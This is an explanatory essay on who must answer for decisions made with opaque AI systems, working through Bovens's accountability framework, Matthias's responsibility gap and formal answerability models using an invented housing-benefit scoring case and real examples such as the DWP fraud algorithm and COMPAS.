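# Accountability for AI decisions when nobody fully understands the system

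## What does it mean to answer for a decision?

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who must explain and justify a decision that an artificial intelligence system made or helped to make, who may demand the explanation, and what can follow if the explanation is poor. The question matters because organisations already use such systems in decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*). Many of these systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on data instead of writing out the decision rules. Afterwards, often even they cannot say why the model gave one output and not another. Opacity, the condition in which people cannot tell how a system reaches its outputs, also has more ordinary causes, such as trade secrets.

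In an invented case, a tenant applies to her city for housing benefit. The benefits office runs every claim through a scoring tool bought from a software vendor. The tool sends the text of each claim to a language model that another company built and hosts, then converts the reply into a score. It rates this tenant's claim as suspect. A caseworker sees the rating and finds nothing in the file that counts against it, so the city refuses the benefit. When the tenant asks why, the caseworker can point to the score, the vendor can describe the tool in general terms, and nobody at the model company has heard of her. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the two firms are providers, which develop and supply it.

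One proposed answer to her problem, which may be called the owner-and-record rule, doesn't require anyone to understand the model. An opaque system may make decisions as long as each one has a named owner who must answer for it and a record from which others can reconstruct it. The city would name, say, the head of the benefits office as owner of the refusal, and would keep the claim, the score and a note of the steps between them.

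Both halves of the rule have precedents. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted the principle that institutions are responsible for what their algorithms decide, even when nobody can feasibly explain the results in detail. The philosopher Deborah Johnson quotes this principle in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), along with a companion principle that still encourages explanations. For record-keeping, Cobbe and colleagues draw on English administrative law, in which courts review the whole process of a public decision, from its beginnings to its effects. They propose that organisations keep records at every stage of an automated process so that outsiders can review it too. Whether an owner and a record are enough depends on what "answering for" a decision requires.

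### Bovens's definition

Much of the writing on algorithms takes its idea of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union and wanted a test narrow enough to tell whether an official or agency was accountable. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

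The relation usually runs through three stages: information, debate and judgement. In the tenant's case, the forum might be a tribunal that hears benefit appeals. The city first tells the tribunal what it did with the claim and why it thinks it acted rightly. A page on the city's website about its use of AI would not be enough, because the explanation has to go to a particular forum. The tribunal can then question the city on whether its information is adequate and its conduct legitimate. It might ask who chose the threshold for "suspect", or why the caseworker treated the score as decisive. Finally, the tribunal passes judgement and may overturn the refusal. Giving reasons and taking questions on them make up answerability, which is only part of accountability.

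Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences, since some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, separates accountability from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. Consequences can include a fine or the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

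Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that limited the power of the English king. Its clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force. Without that threat, the king could have ignored their complaint. Similarly, under the owner-and-record rule, the head of the benefits office is only a contact person if she can face no consequences, whatever the tribunal makes of her answers.

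### To whom, who, about what, and why

Bovens classifies accountability relations by who answers, to whom, about what, and why. He distinguishes five types of forum that an actor may answer to, and the tenant's refusal could come before all of them.

| Type of accountability | A forum in the tenant's case | What it would mainly want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Political | The city council, and behind it the voters | Whether the city should use such a tool at all |
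| Legal | A court or benefits tribunal | Whether the refusal was lawful |
| Administrative | An ombudsman or auditor | Whether the office handled claims properly and spent its money well |
| Professional | A professional body for software engineers | Whether its members kept to the standards of their trade |
| Social | A tenants' association | How the tool treats people like its members |

These forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they may well reach different verdicts on the same refusal. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. It makes it hard to rely on a single record, because a file that satisfies the tribunal may contain nothing to help the council judge whether the tool was worth having.

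They also give the city different reasons to answer. The tribunal can compel an account, which Bovens calls vertical accountability. The tenants' association can appeal only to the city's sense of obligation or its fear of embarrassment, which is horizontal accountability. An ombudsman usually provides a diagonal kind, with few powers of enforcement but the ability to report to a parliament or minister who has more. The tenant herself can ask for an account, but she has to go to the tribunal to be sure of getting one.

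When many people contribute to a decision, it is harder to settle who should answer for it, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Forums can treat the whole organisation as one actor, so that the city answers as a legal body. They can begin with the highest official, who answers for everyone below, or judge each individual by what he or she contributed. They can also pick any member to answer for all, though Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. The rule's named owner looks most like his hierarchical accountability, since the head of the benefits office answers for a score she did not compute and a refusal she may never have seen. The tribunal knows whom to summon, but, as Bovens observes, a penalty for the person at the top may bear little proportion to anything that person did.

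Bovens lists money, procedure and product among the subjects an account can cover. The tribunal may ask whether the office followed its own steps or whether the tenant qualified for the benefit. A record is more useful for the question about procedure. It can show that every step took place in the right order without showing whether anything was wrong with the claim.

### What accountability is often mistaken for

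If the city published the vendor's code, the contract and the test results, it would be transparent. Bovens counts transparency as a precondition of accountability because forums need information, but it does not by itself bring the city's conduct before any particular forum. Maranke Wieringa, in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), describes transparency as passive, an invitation to "see for yourself how it works", while accountability obliges someone to come forward and explain how it works and why.

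Explainability, the effort to make a model's workings intelligible to people, also falls short. If the vendor could show that one sentence in the claim, about a sister who had moved out, raised the score, the tenant would learn something useful. But she still would not know why the city thought a text-scoring tool was fit to judge claims, or who found its error rate tolerable. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions they made when designing it, and explaining the model does not reveal these.

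Blame is a verdict that someone did wrong, whereas accountability includes the process by which a forum finds out whether anyone did. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) compares the moral idea of answering for blameworthy action with Bovens's idea of a social arrangement in which people owe an account because of their role. On the second view, the head of the benefits office must appear before the tribunal because of her post, and she may leave with her reputation intact. But separating accountability from blame can also reduce accountability to an empty ritual. Johnson recalls Richard Nixon's statement after the Watergate break-in that he was "responsible but not to blame". A named owner could similarly accept responsibility at a press conference without explaining anything.

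Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, can exist without blame or an explanation of the decision. For example, the city might pay the tenant everything she lost and never explain the refusal.

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. As a virtue, it is a term of praise for officials who act openly and fairly, and its standards vary with the role and change over time. The word appeals to politicians. A survey that Bovens cites found it in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the United States Congress between 2001 and 2006, though most of those bills hardly used it again. As a mechanism, accountability is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account, whether or not the actor is willing. The owner-and-record rule proposes a mechanism, so it has to work even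 when the head of office is evasive.

### Accountability as a practice with standards

Johnson adopts the elements of Bovens's definition but objects that it describes accountability only where it already exists. On her reading, the definition requires actor and forum to agree that the actor owes an explanation. A president who denied owing one would then fall outside accountability altogether, so nobody could ever defy it. Bovens does allow for formal duties, which bind an actor whatever the actor believes, so the objection applies mainly to informal cases. Johnson instead treats accountability as a social practice of actors, forums, shared norms, public performance and sanctions that serves to constrain power. Such a practice can be only partly in place, and forums that keep demanding an explanation may in time create the expectation that one is due.

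Johnson's example of a mature practice is the inquiry after a bridge collapse. Investigators who trace the failure to one beam can ask whether the manufacturer made it properly, whether the engineers specified the right dimensions, whether the builders installed it correctly and whether somebody allowed too much weight on the bridge. Each question relies on a standard that the trade already accepts. In 2022, she found that algorithms mostly lacked such standards, for instance for selecting data or for deciding that a model is accurate enough. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also requires standards for judging conduct, because the relation between actor and forum does not hold without them.

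This gap could decide the tenant's case. The record might show that the tool wrongly flagged one honest claim in fifty when the vendor tested it. The owner could report that figure truthfully and the tribunal could verify it. But unless someone had settled how many honest claimants a city may wrongly flag, the tribunal could not judge whether the error rate was acceptable.

Johnson argues that the tool itself cannot be the actor, because algorithms cannot hold beliefs or obligations, explain themselves, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Part of that argument is now dated, since a language model will readily produce an explanation and respond to follow-up questions. The points about obligations and consequences are stronger, because a tribunal cannot discipline a scoring tool. Kun seems to disagree with Johnson when he describes the AI as the agent that a forum holds to account,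 but in his mechanism the forum puts its questions to "a responsible party". In practice, the tribunal deals with people and organisations under both accounts.

### Wieringa's adaptation to algorithms

Wieringa adapted Bovens's scheme to algorithms, drawing on a systematic review that narrowed 242 articles to a core of 93. She defines algorithmic accountability as a networked account of a system through all the stages of its life. The people who commission, develop and use the system each owe part of that account. They may owe it to different forums, some of which want the whole account and others only one part. One of her examples, a private company that builds a fraud-detection algorithm for a municipality, is close to the tenant's case.

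In that case the account would begin before the tool existed. The city would have to say why it wanted automated scoring, what alternatives it considered and who decided what error rate was acceptable. The vendor would have to say how it tested the tool during development, what it changed as a result and how much discretion it meant to leave the caseworker. Once the tool was in use, the account would also have to cover whether it still did what its specification promised and what the office could tell a claimant about her own result. Wieringa argues that regular checks matter because software can lock in one reading of a policy for as long as it runs, whereas a civil servant would have adjusted to new political circumstances.

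To meet Wieringa's definition, the rule has to cover the earlier decisions to buy, configure and keep the tool. A record that starts on the day the tenant's claim arrives would miss most of this, and so would an owner whose duties start that day. The vendor and the model company will hold some of the necessary documents, and Wieringa notes that a partner's commercial interests can limit what the main organisation can disclose.

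### Which kinds of opacity the rule could cure

How much a record helps depends on why people cannot see how the decision was made. Cobbe and colleagues classify these reasons, building on work by Jenna Burrell.

The rule works best against a simple failure to keep records, which they call unwitting opacity. People who design or run a process often do not think to record its organisational side. Perhaps nobody in the benefits office noted why the threshold for "suspect" sits where it does, and the official who chose it has left. A duty to keep records addresses this directly.

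Deliberate secrecy is a harder case. Cobbe and colleagues expect good records to help a great deal here too, but one of their examples suggests that records are of little use to a forum that isn't allowed to see them. In Australia, an applicant asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and was refused because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property. The tenant's city would need contracts with both firms, or a law, that gave the tribunal access to the records.

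An owner may help more than the record when people lack the expertise to understand the system. A log of model calls means little to a judge, but an owner who must answer questions has to explain it in terms the judge can follow, or bring someone who can. This at least shifts the work away from the tenant. Cobbe and colleagues complain that many proposals for explaining models leave the people affected to understand and challenge them, though these people often have no real choice about being subject to the decision. More documentation can also make matters worse, because an office that sends the tribunal every file it holds may bury the relevant page, deliberately or through carelessness.

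The last obstacle is the nature of the model, since even an expert with full access may find no humanly intelligible reason for the language model's answer. A record can preserve the input text, the score and what the caseworker did next without supplying that reason. Early writers on the subject concluded that this creates a "responsibility gap", because people cannot answer for what they could not understand. Defenders of the owner-and-record rule reject that inference, and can argue that human decision-makers are opaque too. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) accepts the comparison but points out that institutions have long worked around the opacity of human judgement, with written criteria for important decisions, training against bias, and panels in place of single judges. A city that relies on the comparison would have to identify equivalent safeguards for its scoring tool.

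## Does holding someone to account require understanding the model?

The best-known argument that it does comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, was writing about learning machines, which change their own rules while they operate. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own program since installation, so nobody at the firm could have predicted or prevented the delay. The reasoning has four steps:

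1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
3. Nobody else has that control either, since such machines are often too fast or too well informed for a human expert to supervise.
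4. So, for a growing class of machine actions, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society cannot avoid it by giving up the machines, because simpler programs that people could check are not capable of tasks such as planetary exploration or automated diagnosis.

If the argument covers the tenant's refusal, the owner-and-record rule is unjust, because the city would be making the head of the benefits office answer for a score she could not foresee or control.

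### Control over the score and control over its use

The second step is weaker for the tenant's case than for the lift. Matthias says people can still learn how a trained neural network behaves by feeding it test patterns and checking the output. He thinks this check fails when the machine keeps learning during use, because the system in use is no longer the one people tested. A language model like the one behind the tenant's score usually doesn't learn during use. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed between updates. The vendor can therefore run a thousand old claims through the tool and count the mistakes, even though nobody can predict the next claim's score by reading the weights.

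Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he says, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. An owner's knowledge of error rates would be irrelevant if responsibility required foresight of the particular mistake, but we don't normally require that. We hold a driver who sets out with worn brakes responsible because she knew about the brakes, even though she had no idea whom she would hit.

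This suggests that any fault lies in the choice to deploy. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who think that responsibility gaps are real, accept this in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A military commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously sending an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. A manager at a car company can also be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be at fault for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is the more important one for the tenant.

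The city might still plead ignorance. A post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2025) addresses this defense using the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which is what we know we don't know, and opaque ignorance, which is what we cannot yet imagine. A city that buys a scoring tool knows it will be unable to trace the scores, and it can design tests around that weakness. It has therefore accepted the risk that it won't be able to explain a score. It has a better excuse if the tool fails in a way nobody had thought to test for.

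*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. Families of deceased patients sued over an algorithm called nH Predict, which they said had denied care that physicians had approved. They alleged that the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool served only as a clinical guide. To decide who is right, a court would need to find out what the company knew about the algorithm's results and how its staff used them, but not how the algorithm produced them.

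Matthias's claim that we cannot do without such machines also fits a Mars rover better than a benefits office. Caseworkers can read housing claims, though more slowly, so the city had an alternative and decided against it.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), Martin Hilbert denies that there is a responsibility gap in principle. He argues that human intentions shape a machine-learning system at every stage, because people choose its objective, its training data, where it is used and with what safeguards. He compares a model to a die. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the spread of outcomes and is responsible for the risks that this spread foreseeably carries. On this view, a person's degree of responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and what they knew or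 should have known.

Hilbert's chain of intentions guarantees that a forum will find someone to question, but possibly no one at fault, since everyone along the chain may have taken reasonable care. Hilbert also accepts that the chain would break if a system could replace its goals with ones that didn't come from any human input. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a more mundane exception, an AI that causes harm and has no identifiable human owner. The owner-and-record rule would bar such a system from making any decisions.

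The head of the benefits office might be able to close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. On Matthias's own account, an operator who runs an ordinary machine according to its specification signals that she accepts responsibility for the consequences, because she knows from the manual what to expect. A scoring tool has no manual of that kind, but test results can give her some of the same information. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that officials can take on responsibility for a system's outputs when they have enough insight to tell whether it is performing correctly. Without that insight, her signature would do little more than establish whom the tribunal should summon.

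### What remains of the gap

Some philosophers accept leaving part of the gap open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. We accept that nobody is culpable in those cases, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk of failure as far as technology allows.

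Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but they think this reply assumes what it needs to show. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry about letting technical experts set the threshold, because experts may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect while a well-informed public disagrees. For much the same reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion.

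Their larger objection is that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. He described the gap in culpability, where each person who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. The caseworker relied on the score, her manager relied on the vendor, and the vendor relied on its tests.

A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their decisions to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a deep-learning system's diagnosis. The caseworker is in the same position when the tenant asks what was wrong with her claim.

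Public accountability suffers when discretion moves from officials to software engineers and data analysts. They often work at private firms, and no public forum normally examines their work. In several American states, contractors who ran digital welfare systems could not or would not say why those systems had failed.

The last gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. A manager may not see preventing harm as part of her job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it.

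Placing fault in the choice to deploy deals with much of the culpability gap. Naming an owner could also help with active responsibility, since she would know from the start that she will have to answer. This reply helps the caseworker less, who still has no explanation to give the tenant. It also doesn't address the power of the firms involved. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

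### Who is to blame and who must compensate

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to provide compensation. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not answer the other.

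Suppose the tribunal finds that the tenant was entitled to her benefit all along. To decide whether anyone is to blame, it would need to learn what people knew and what they could have done, such as whether the head of the office had read the vendor's test results and whether the caseworker had the authority and time to overrule the score. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, gave its participants four factors to look for in each party: whether it helped to cause the harm, whether it did so intentionally, whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm, and whether it could have prevented it with reasonable effort. A juror can judge all four without knowing how the model works inside, although the last may depend on whether reasonable testing would have exposed the weakness.

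To award compensation, the tribunal would need to know that the refusal was wrong, what it cost the tenant and who is legally required to pay. Causation is fairly simple in her case. The caseworker found nothing in the file that counted against her, so the city would presumably have paid if not for the score. The tribunal would not need to know why the model produced that score, because the reason doesn't change how much rent she owes.

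The questions of blame and compensation can have different answers. The city might owe the tenant money even though everyone had acted with care. Or a manager might be to blame for ignoring a clear warning about the tool, but the city would have nothing to compensate if a colleague reversed the refusal the next morning, before the tenant lost anything.

Opacity causes more trouble when the city, the vendor and the model company have to divide the compensation between them, or when the law requires the tenant to prove fault. Hilbert considers this a problem of evidence, because the harm may have been plainly foreseeable even though nobody can trace it to a particular design decision. A pooled fund could compensate the tenant without settling who was to blame. Hilbert cites the American vaccine-injury programme, where about six in ten awards come from settlements that don't decide whether the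 vaccine caused the injury. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci caution that compensation is a weak incentive for firms that can easily afford it, and that liability doesn't cover risky conduct that hasn't yet caused provable harm.

The tenant instead asked why the city had refused her, which is a demand for answerability. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person who falls short may have an excuse, such as ignorance she could not reasonably have dispelled. The excuse protects her from blame, but she has to answer before anyone can accept the excuse. So even if Matthias were right that nobody deserves blame for the score, the head of the benefits office could still owe the tribunal an account. Matthias himself says that responsibility can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, and the head of the office can explain hers without being able to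 explain the model's output.

### Medicines and institutions

People rely on many things they do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century while its mechanism remains uncertain. The justification for prescribing them was evidence that they helped. Theory has often been a poor substitute for such evidence. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably had a plausible mechanism.

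Applied to AI, the same reasoning becomes what *The Allure of Simplicity* describes as a consistency argument, that people should judge machine-learning models by the standards of evidence they use for other medical interventions. If careful trials show that an opaque model detects disease better than the alternatives, refusing it because nobody can explain it will harm some patients. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a related conclusion, that people can trust a model they cannot explain if they can justify using it. On this view, the head of the benefits office could defend the tool by showing the tribunal that it made fewer mistakes than her caseworkers had.

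Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, observed in a 2025 talk that human institutions far more complex than AI function adequately although no individual understands them in every detail (*AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*). Parliament questions a minister even though she does not know everything that happens in her department. Bryson told InfoQ (2026) that nobody is going to audit what each neuron in a network does. Audits under European law examine the process: whether the developers followed best practice, what tests they ran and how they knew the system was ready for release.

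### Inscrutability as a choice

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll takes this further in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because whoever puts one to use must have had reasons for deciding that it was fit for some purpose. Others can ask for those reasons, and can ask what the system was for, which alternatives its designers considered and why they rejected them. They can also study the system from outside by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely people under arrest are to be arrested again, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

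Kroll therefore thinks that a claim that nobody can understand a system usually reflects what its controllers chose to design, measure and disclose. He calls it malpractice to apply a learning algorithm to data without asking what the algorithm should capture. He gives the example of a credit model that learns to rate borrowers by the quality of their clothes. The correlation might be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review would reject the model. The benefits tool might likewise have learned to score clumsily written claims as more suspicious, and the vendor could check by rewriting some of them in better English and comparing the scores.

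Kroll also says that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism. That seems too strong for large language models, whose developers often cannot say why an input produced a particular output. His main argument doesn't depend on this claim, but it does require someone to have judged the system fit for its use. This is awkward in the tenant's case, because the model company built a general-purpose model and may never have considered housing benefit. The vendor had to decide whether that model could score claims, and the city had to decide whether the vendor's tool suited its own claimants. If neither did, the tribunal can find them at fault without examining how the model works.

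### How far the comparisons hold

A drug trial tells doctors something about later patients because the drug stays the same and human bodies change slowly. The benefits office's test is a less reliable guide to later claims, because the council may revise its rules, a factory closure may bring in claimants unlike any in the test, or the model company may replace the model. Kroll recommends regular measurement because changes in the world can invalidate the assumptions behind a system's data. Doctors face a milder form of the problem whenever they treat someone who differs from the people in the trial.

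Trials also have to test the right thing. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate for the hospitals that supplied the data, because they sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but using the prediction to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. Similarly, a tool trained on the claims that city investigators chose to pursue might predict whom they tend to suspect but not be very good at finding false claims.

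The comparison with institutions is weaker where it depends on questioning people. A tribunal can ask a caseworker what she noticed in the file and press her when her answers are inconsistent. Bryson accepts this difference. According to DataIQ, she said that we judge whether a human witness was diligent partly by whether we think she is lying, and that we can't do this with AI. She replies that we can inspect a system's code, logs, reliability and outcomes instead. These may well be better evidence of how the tool treats claimants in general than a confident witness would be, but they are less help to a tenant who wants to know what in her own claim caused the problem.

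A model's errors also spread further than one person's. If one caseworker distrusts people who have recently changed address, a tenant she turns away may do better with her colleague. A model with the same fault applies it to every claim it handles, so a second application is likely to meet it again. When a system is widely used, even a tiny rate can affect many people. Hilbert cites an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. Repetition does have one advantage, because a consistent error shows up if someone is collecting statistics, and a single correction can remove it from every later decision.

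Some writers conclude that evidence of accuracy is not enough. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that high-stakes decisions need explanations, and that people should avoid uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave humans to check the outputs. It still permits opaque systems in a supporting role, provided that someone can explain the decision itself. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every unexplained tool. The decision to refuse the tenant fails this test because the score was the only thing against her, so the city has no other reason to give. An owner who used the tool only to choose which files to read first would be in a much stronger position, since any refusal would rest on something in the file.

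### What an owner has to know

An owner can therefore answer for a system without understanding its internals, but she must know something about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition they call tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, be aware that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it, and be able to fulfil that role. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) likewise calls for understanding that suits the assigned responsibility, together with access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. For the head of the benefits office, this means four things.

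She has to know which kinds of claim the tool was tested on, from which period, under which benefit rules and with which version of the model. If the tenant wrote through an interpreter and the test contained no such claims, the tribunal can learn little about her from the vendor's figures.

The owner also has to know the tool's error rates, including what share of the claims it flags are honest. Even a tool that wrongly flags only one honest claim in fifty can flag more honest claims than false ones. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the tool catches 80 of those. It will also flag 198 of the 9,900 honest claims, so about seven in ten of the 278 flagged claims will be honest. An owner who knew this could hardly let caseworkers refuse a claim because it was flagged. She would also need the figures for different groups of claimants, since a low average error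 rate can hide a high one among, say, people whose household has just changed.

The person responsible for the office's decisions also has a duty to look for failures that others have already found, because whoever holds her to account can fairly ask why she never did. The vendor may know that the tool misreads claims with missing pages, and the office's own appeals will show which refusals were overturned.

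Finally, she must know how to stop the tool and have the authority to do it. She must decide beforehand what level of error would make her suspend it, who would assess claims in the meantime, and how the office would find and reopen the refusals it had already issued. If only the vendor can switch the tool off, the city should settle that in the contract before it names her as owner.

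## Which questions can be answered about an opaque model's decision?

An owner who knows these things about her tool can truthfully answer many of the tenant's questions, though probably not all. Policy questions are about the city's choice to use the tool, case questions are about what happened to this claim, and reason questions are about why the model responded to the claim as it did.

| Level | What the tenant might ask | Where an answer would come from |
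|---|---|---|
| Policy | Why does the city use this tool? What did the vendor test it on? What error rate did the city accept? | Contracts, test reports, minutes and the people who decided |
| Case | What did the tool read? What was my score, and what was the threshold? What would have changed the result? | The stored claim, score and settings, and fresh runs of the tool on altered claims |
| Reason | Why did the model give my claim that score? | The model's internal workings, as far as anyone can interpret them |

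People can answer policy questions about a model without looking inside it. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the department justified the rollout with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved the wrong amount of benefit. Official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) showed roughly the reverse after three years of use: two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation. The department could have found this discrepancy by comparing the pilot with later results.

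The office can answer most questions about a case by checking its files, if it kept them. To find out what would have changed the result, it also has to run the tool again on an altered claim, but nobody needs to understand the model to do that.

How hard it is to explain the reasons for a decision depends on the tool. If the city used a simple points table, the caseworker could add up the points in front of the tenant. With a language model, even the developers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular result.

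When the tenant asks "Why was I refused?", she could be asking at any of these levels. The city could truthfully reply that her score was above the threshold and the caseworker followed it. But she probably wants to know what was wrong with her claim, and that reply wouldn't tell her.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system: what algorithm it follows as a whole, how programmers implemented that algorithm in code, and how the code ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. She was writing about scientists who rely on opaque software, and she argues that they should seek whichever kind is most useful for the task.

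The model company can read the code that runs its language model, and it could record every number the model computed while processing the tenant's claim. It would still not have an understandable description of the procedure the model learned in training.

### A formal test of whether a question has an answer

Creel's distinction covers the computer, but the tenant's refusal also depended on a caseworker and a threshold somebody chose. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) offers a formal account that covers the whole decision process. It treats transparency as a relation between a process and the questions a particular person needs answered.

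They begin by drawing the process as a network. Its sites hold information, such as the claim, the score or the refusal letter. Its channels are the operations that turn information at some sites into information at others, whether software or a person performs them. In symbols, a network is N = ⟨S, C, ≥⟩, where S is the set of sites, C is the set of channels and ≥ is an ordering that runs from inputs to outputs. The tenant's case would look roughly like this, with the channels in brackets:

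claim → (language model) → reply → (conversion) → score → (threshold) → rating → (caseworker, who also reads the file) → refusal

Anyone who wants more detail can refine the network by splitting a channel into smaller steps. For example, "The city assesses the claim" is a single channel, and the chain above is one way to split it. Each refinement answers a question about how something happens.

A question is then a set of alternatives, each describing one way the process might be. For example, "Does the tool use the tenant's earlier claims?" has two alternatives, one with a path from her earlier claims to the score and one without. The network settles the question if it fits exactly one alternative. It partly settles it if it rules out some alternatives but leaves more than one.

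A question also can't be answered if it depends on a false assumption about the network. Suppose the tenant asks which of her statements the city found to be false. If no step in the process checked whether they were true, no amount of added detail will answer her question.

To answer questions about a particular case, Brännström and colleagues use a trace, which is the same network with the actual values filled in, such as the text, the reply and a score of 75. The trace shows what the tenant's score was, while the network without these values shows only that there was one.

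Finally, they consider what each person can see. Each role, such as claimant or appeals assessor, has a set of legitimate questions, some knowledge of the network's layout and access to some of its values. They compare knowledge of the layout to a manual in a drawer and access to the values to a wall of live gauges. An assessor needs the manual to interpret the gauges, but the manual doesn't show their current readings. The process is transparent to her only if what she can see is enough to answer all her legitimate questions.

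If a score depends on six visible factors and one hidden one, someone who sees only the six should not treat them as the explanation, because the hidden factor might have overridden them all.

### What happened in a municipal recruitment case

Brännström and colleagues applied the method to a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers modelled the tool and the existing hiring process from documents and more than ten hours of interviews. Brännström co-owns the firm that was paid to carry out the assessment, although the firm was not paid for the academic work.

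Some questions about the tool had clear answers. For example, it did not use CVs in scoring, because its developers had designed it to exclude them. It was unclear whether any given candidate had been scored automatically, since three routes used software and a fourth sent answers to human evaluators. The researchers also asked how the software scored free-text answers, but the network contained nothing between the answer and the score. They note that there may be little more to describe if that step is an opaque model. The tenant's question about reasons fails at the same point.

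They also compared three ways of adopting the tool. If it only took in applications and filtered out candidates who lacked mandatory qualifications, every question would remain as answerable as before. If its scores replaced the recruiters' first scoring, an appeals assessor could only partly establish what a decision was based on. If it also chose who got an interview, no human assessor would see the candidates below the cut, so a recruiter could no longer say whether one of them met the criteria. These are predictions from the model, because the municipality hadn't yet adopted the tool.

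The two most damaging gaps had little to do with machine learning. First, recruiters and managers chose their shortlists in meetings that left only rough scores and personal notes. Even without the tool, an HR manager could not tell from the records how they had reached a decision. Second, the tool did not show which candidates the human evaluators had scored. Those evaluators took earlier answers into account, while the software scored each answer separately, so the same total could mean different things. An assessor who found competent answers with uniformly low scores could not tell whether a person or the software had scored them.

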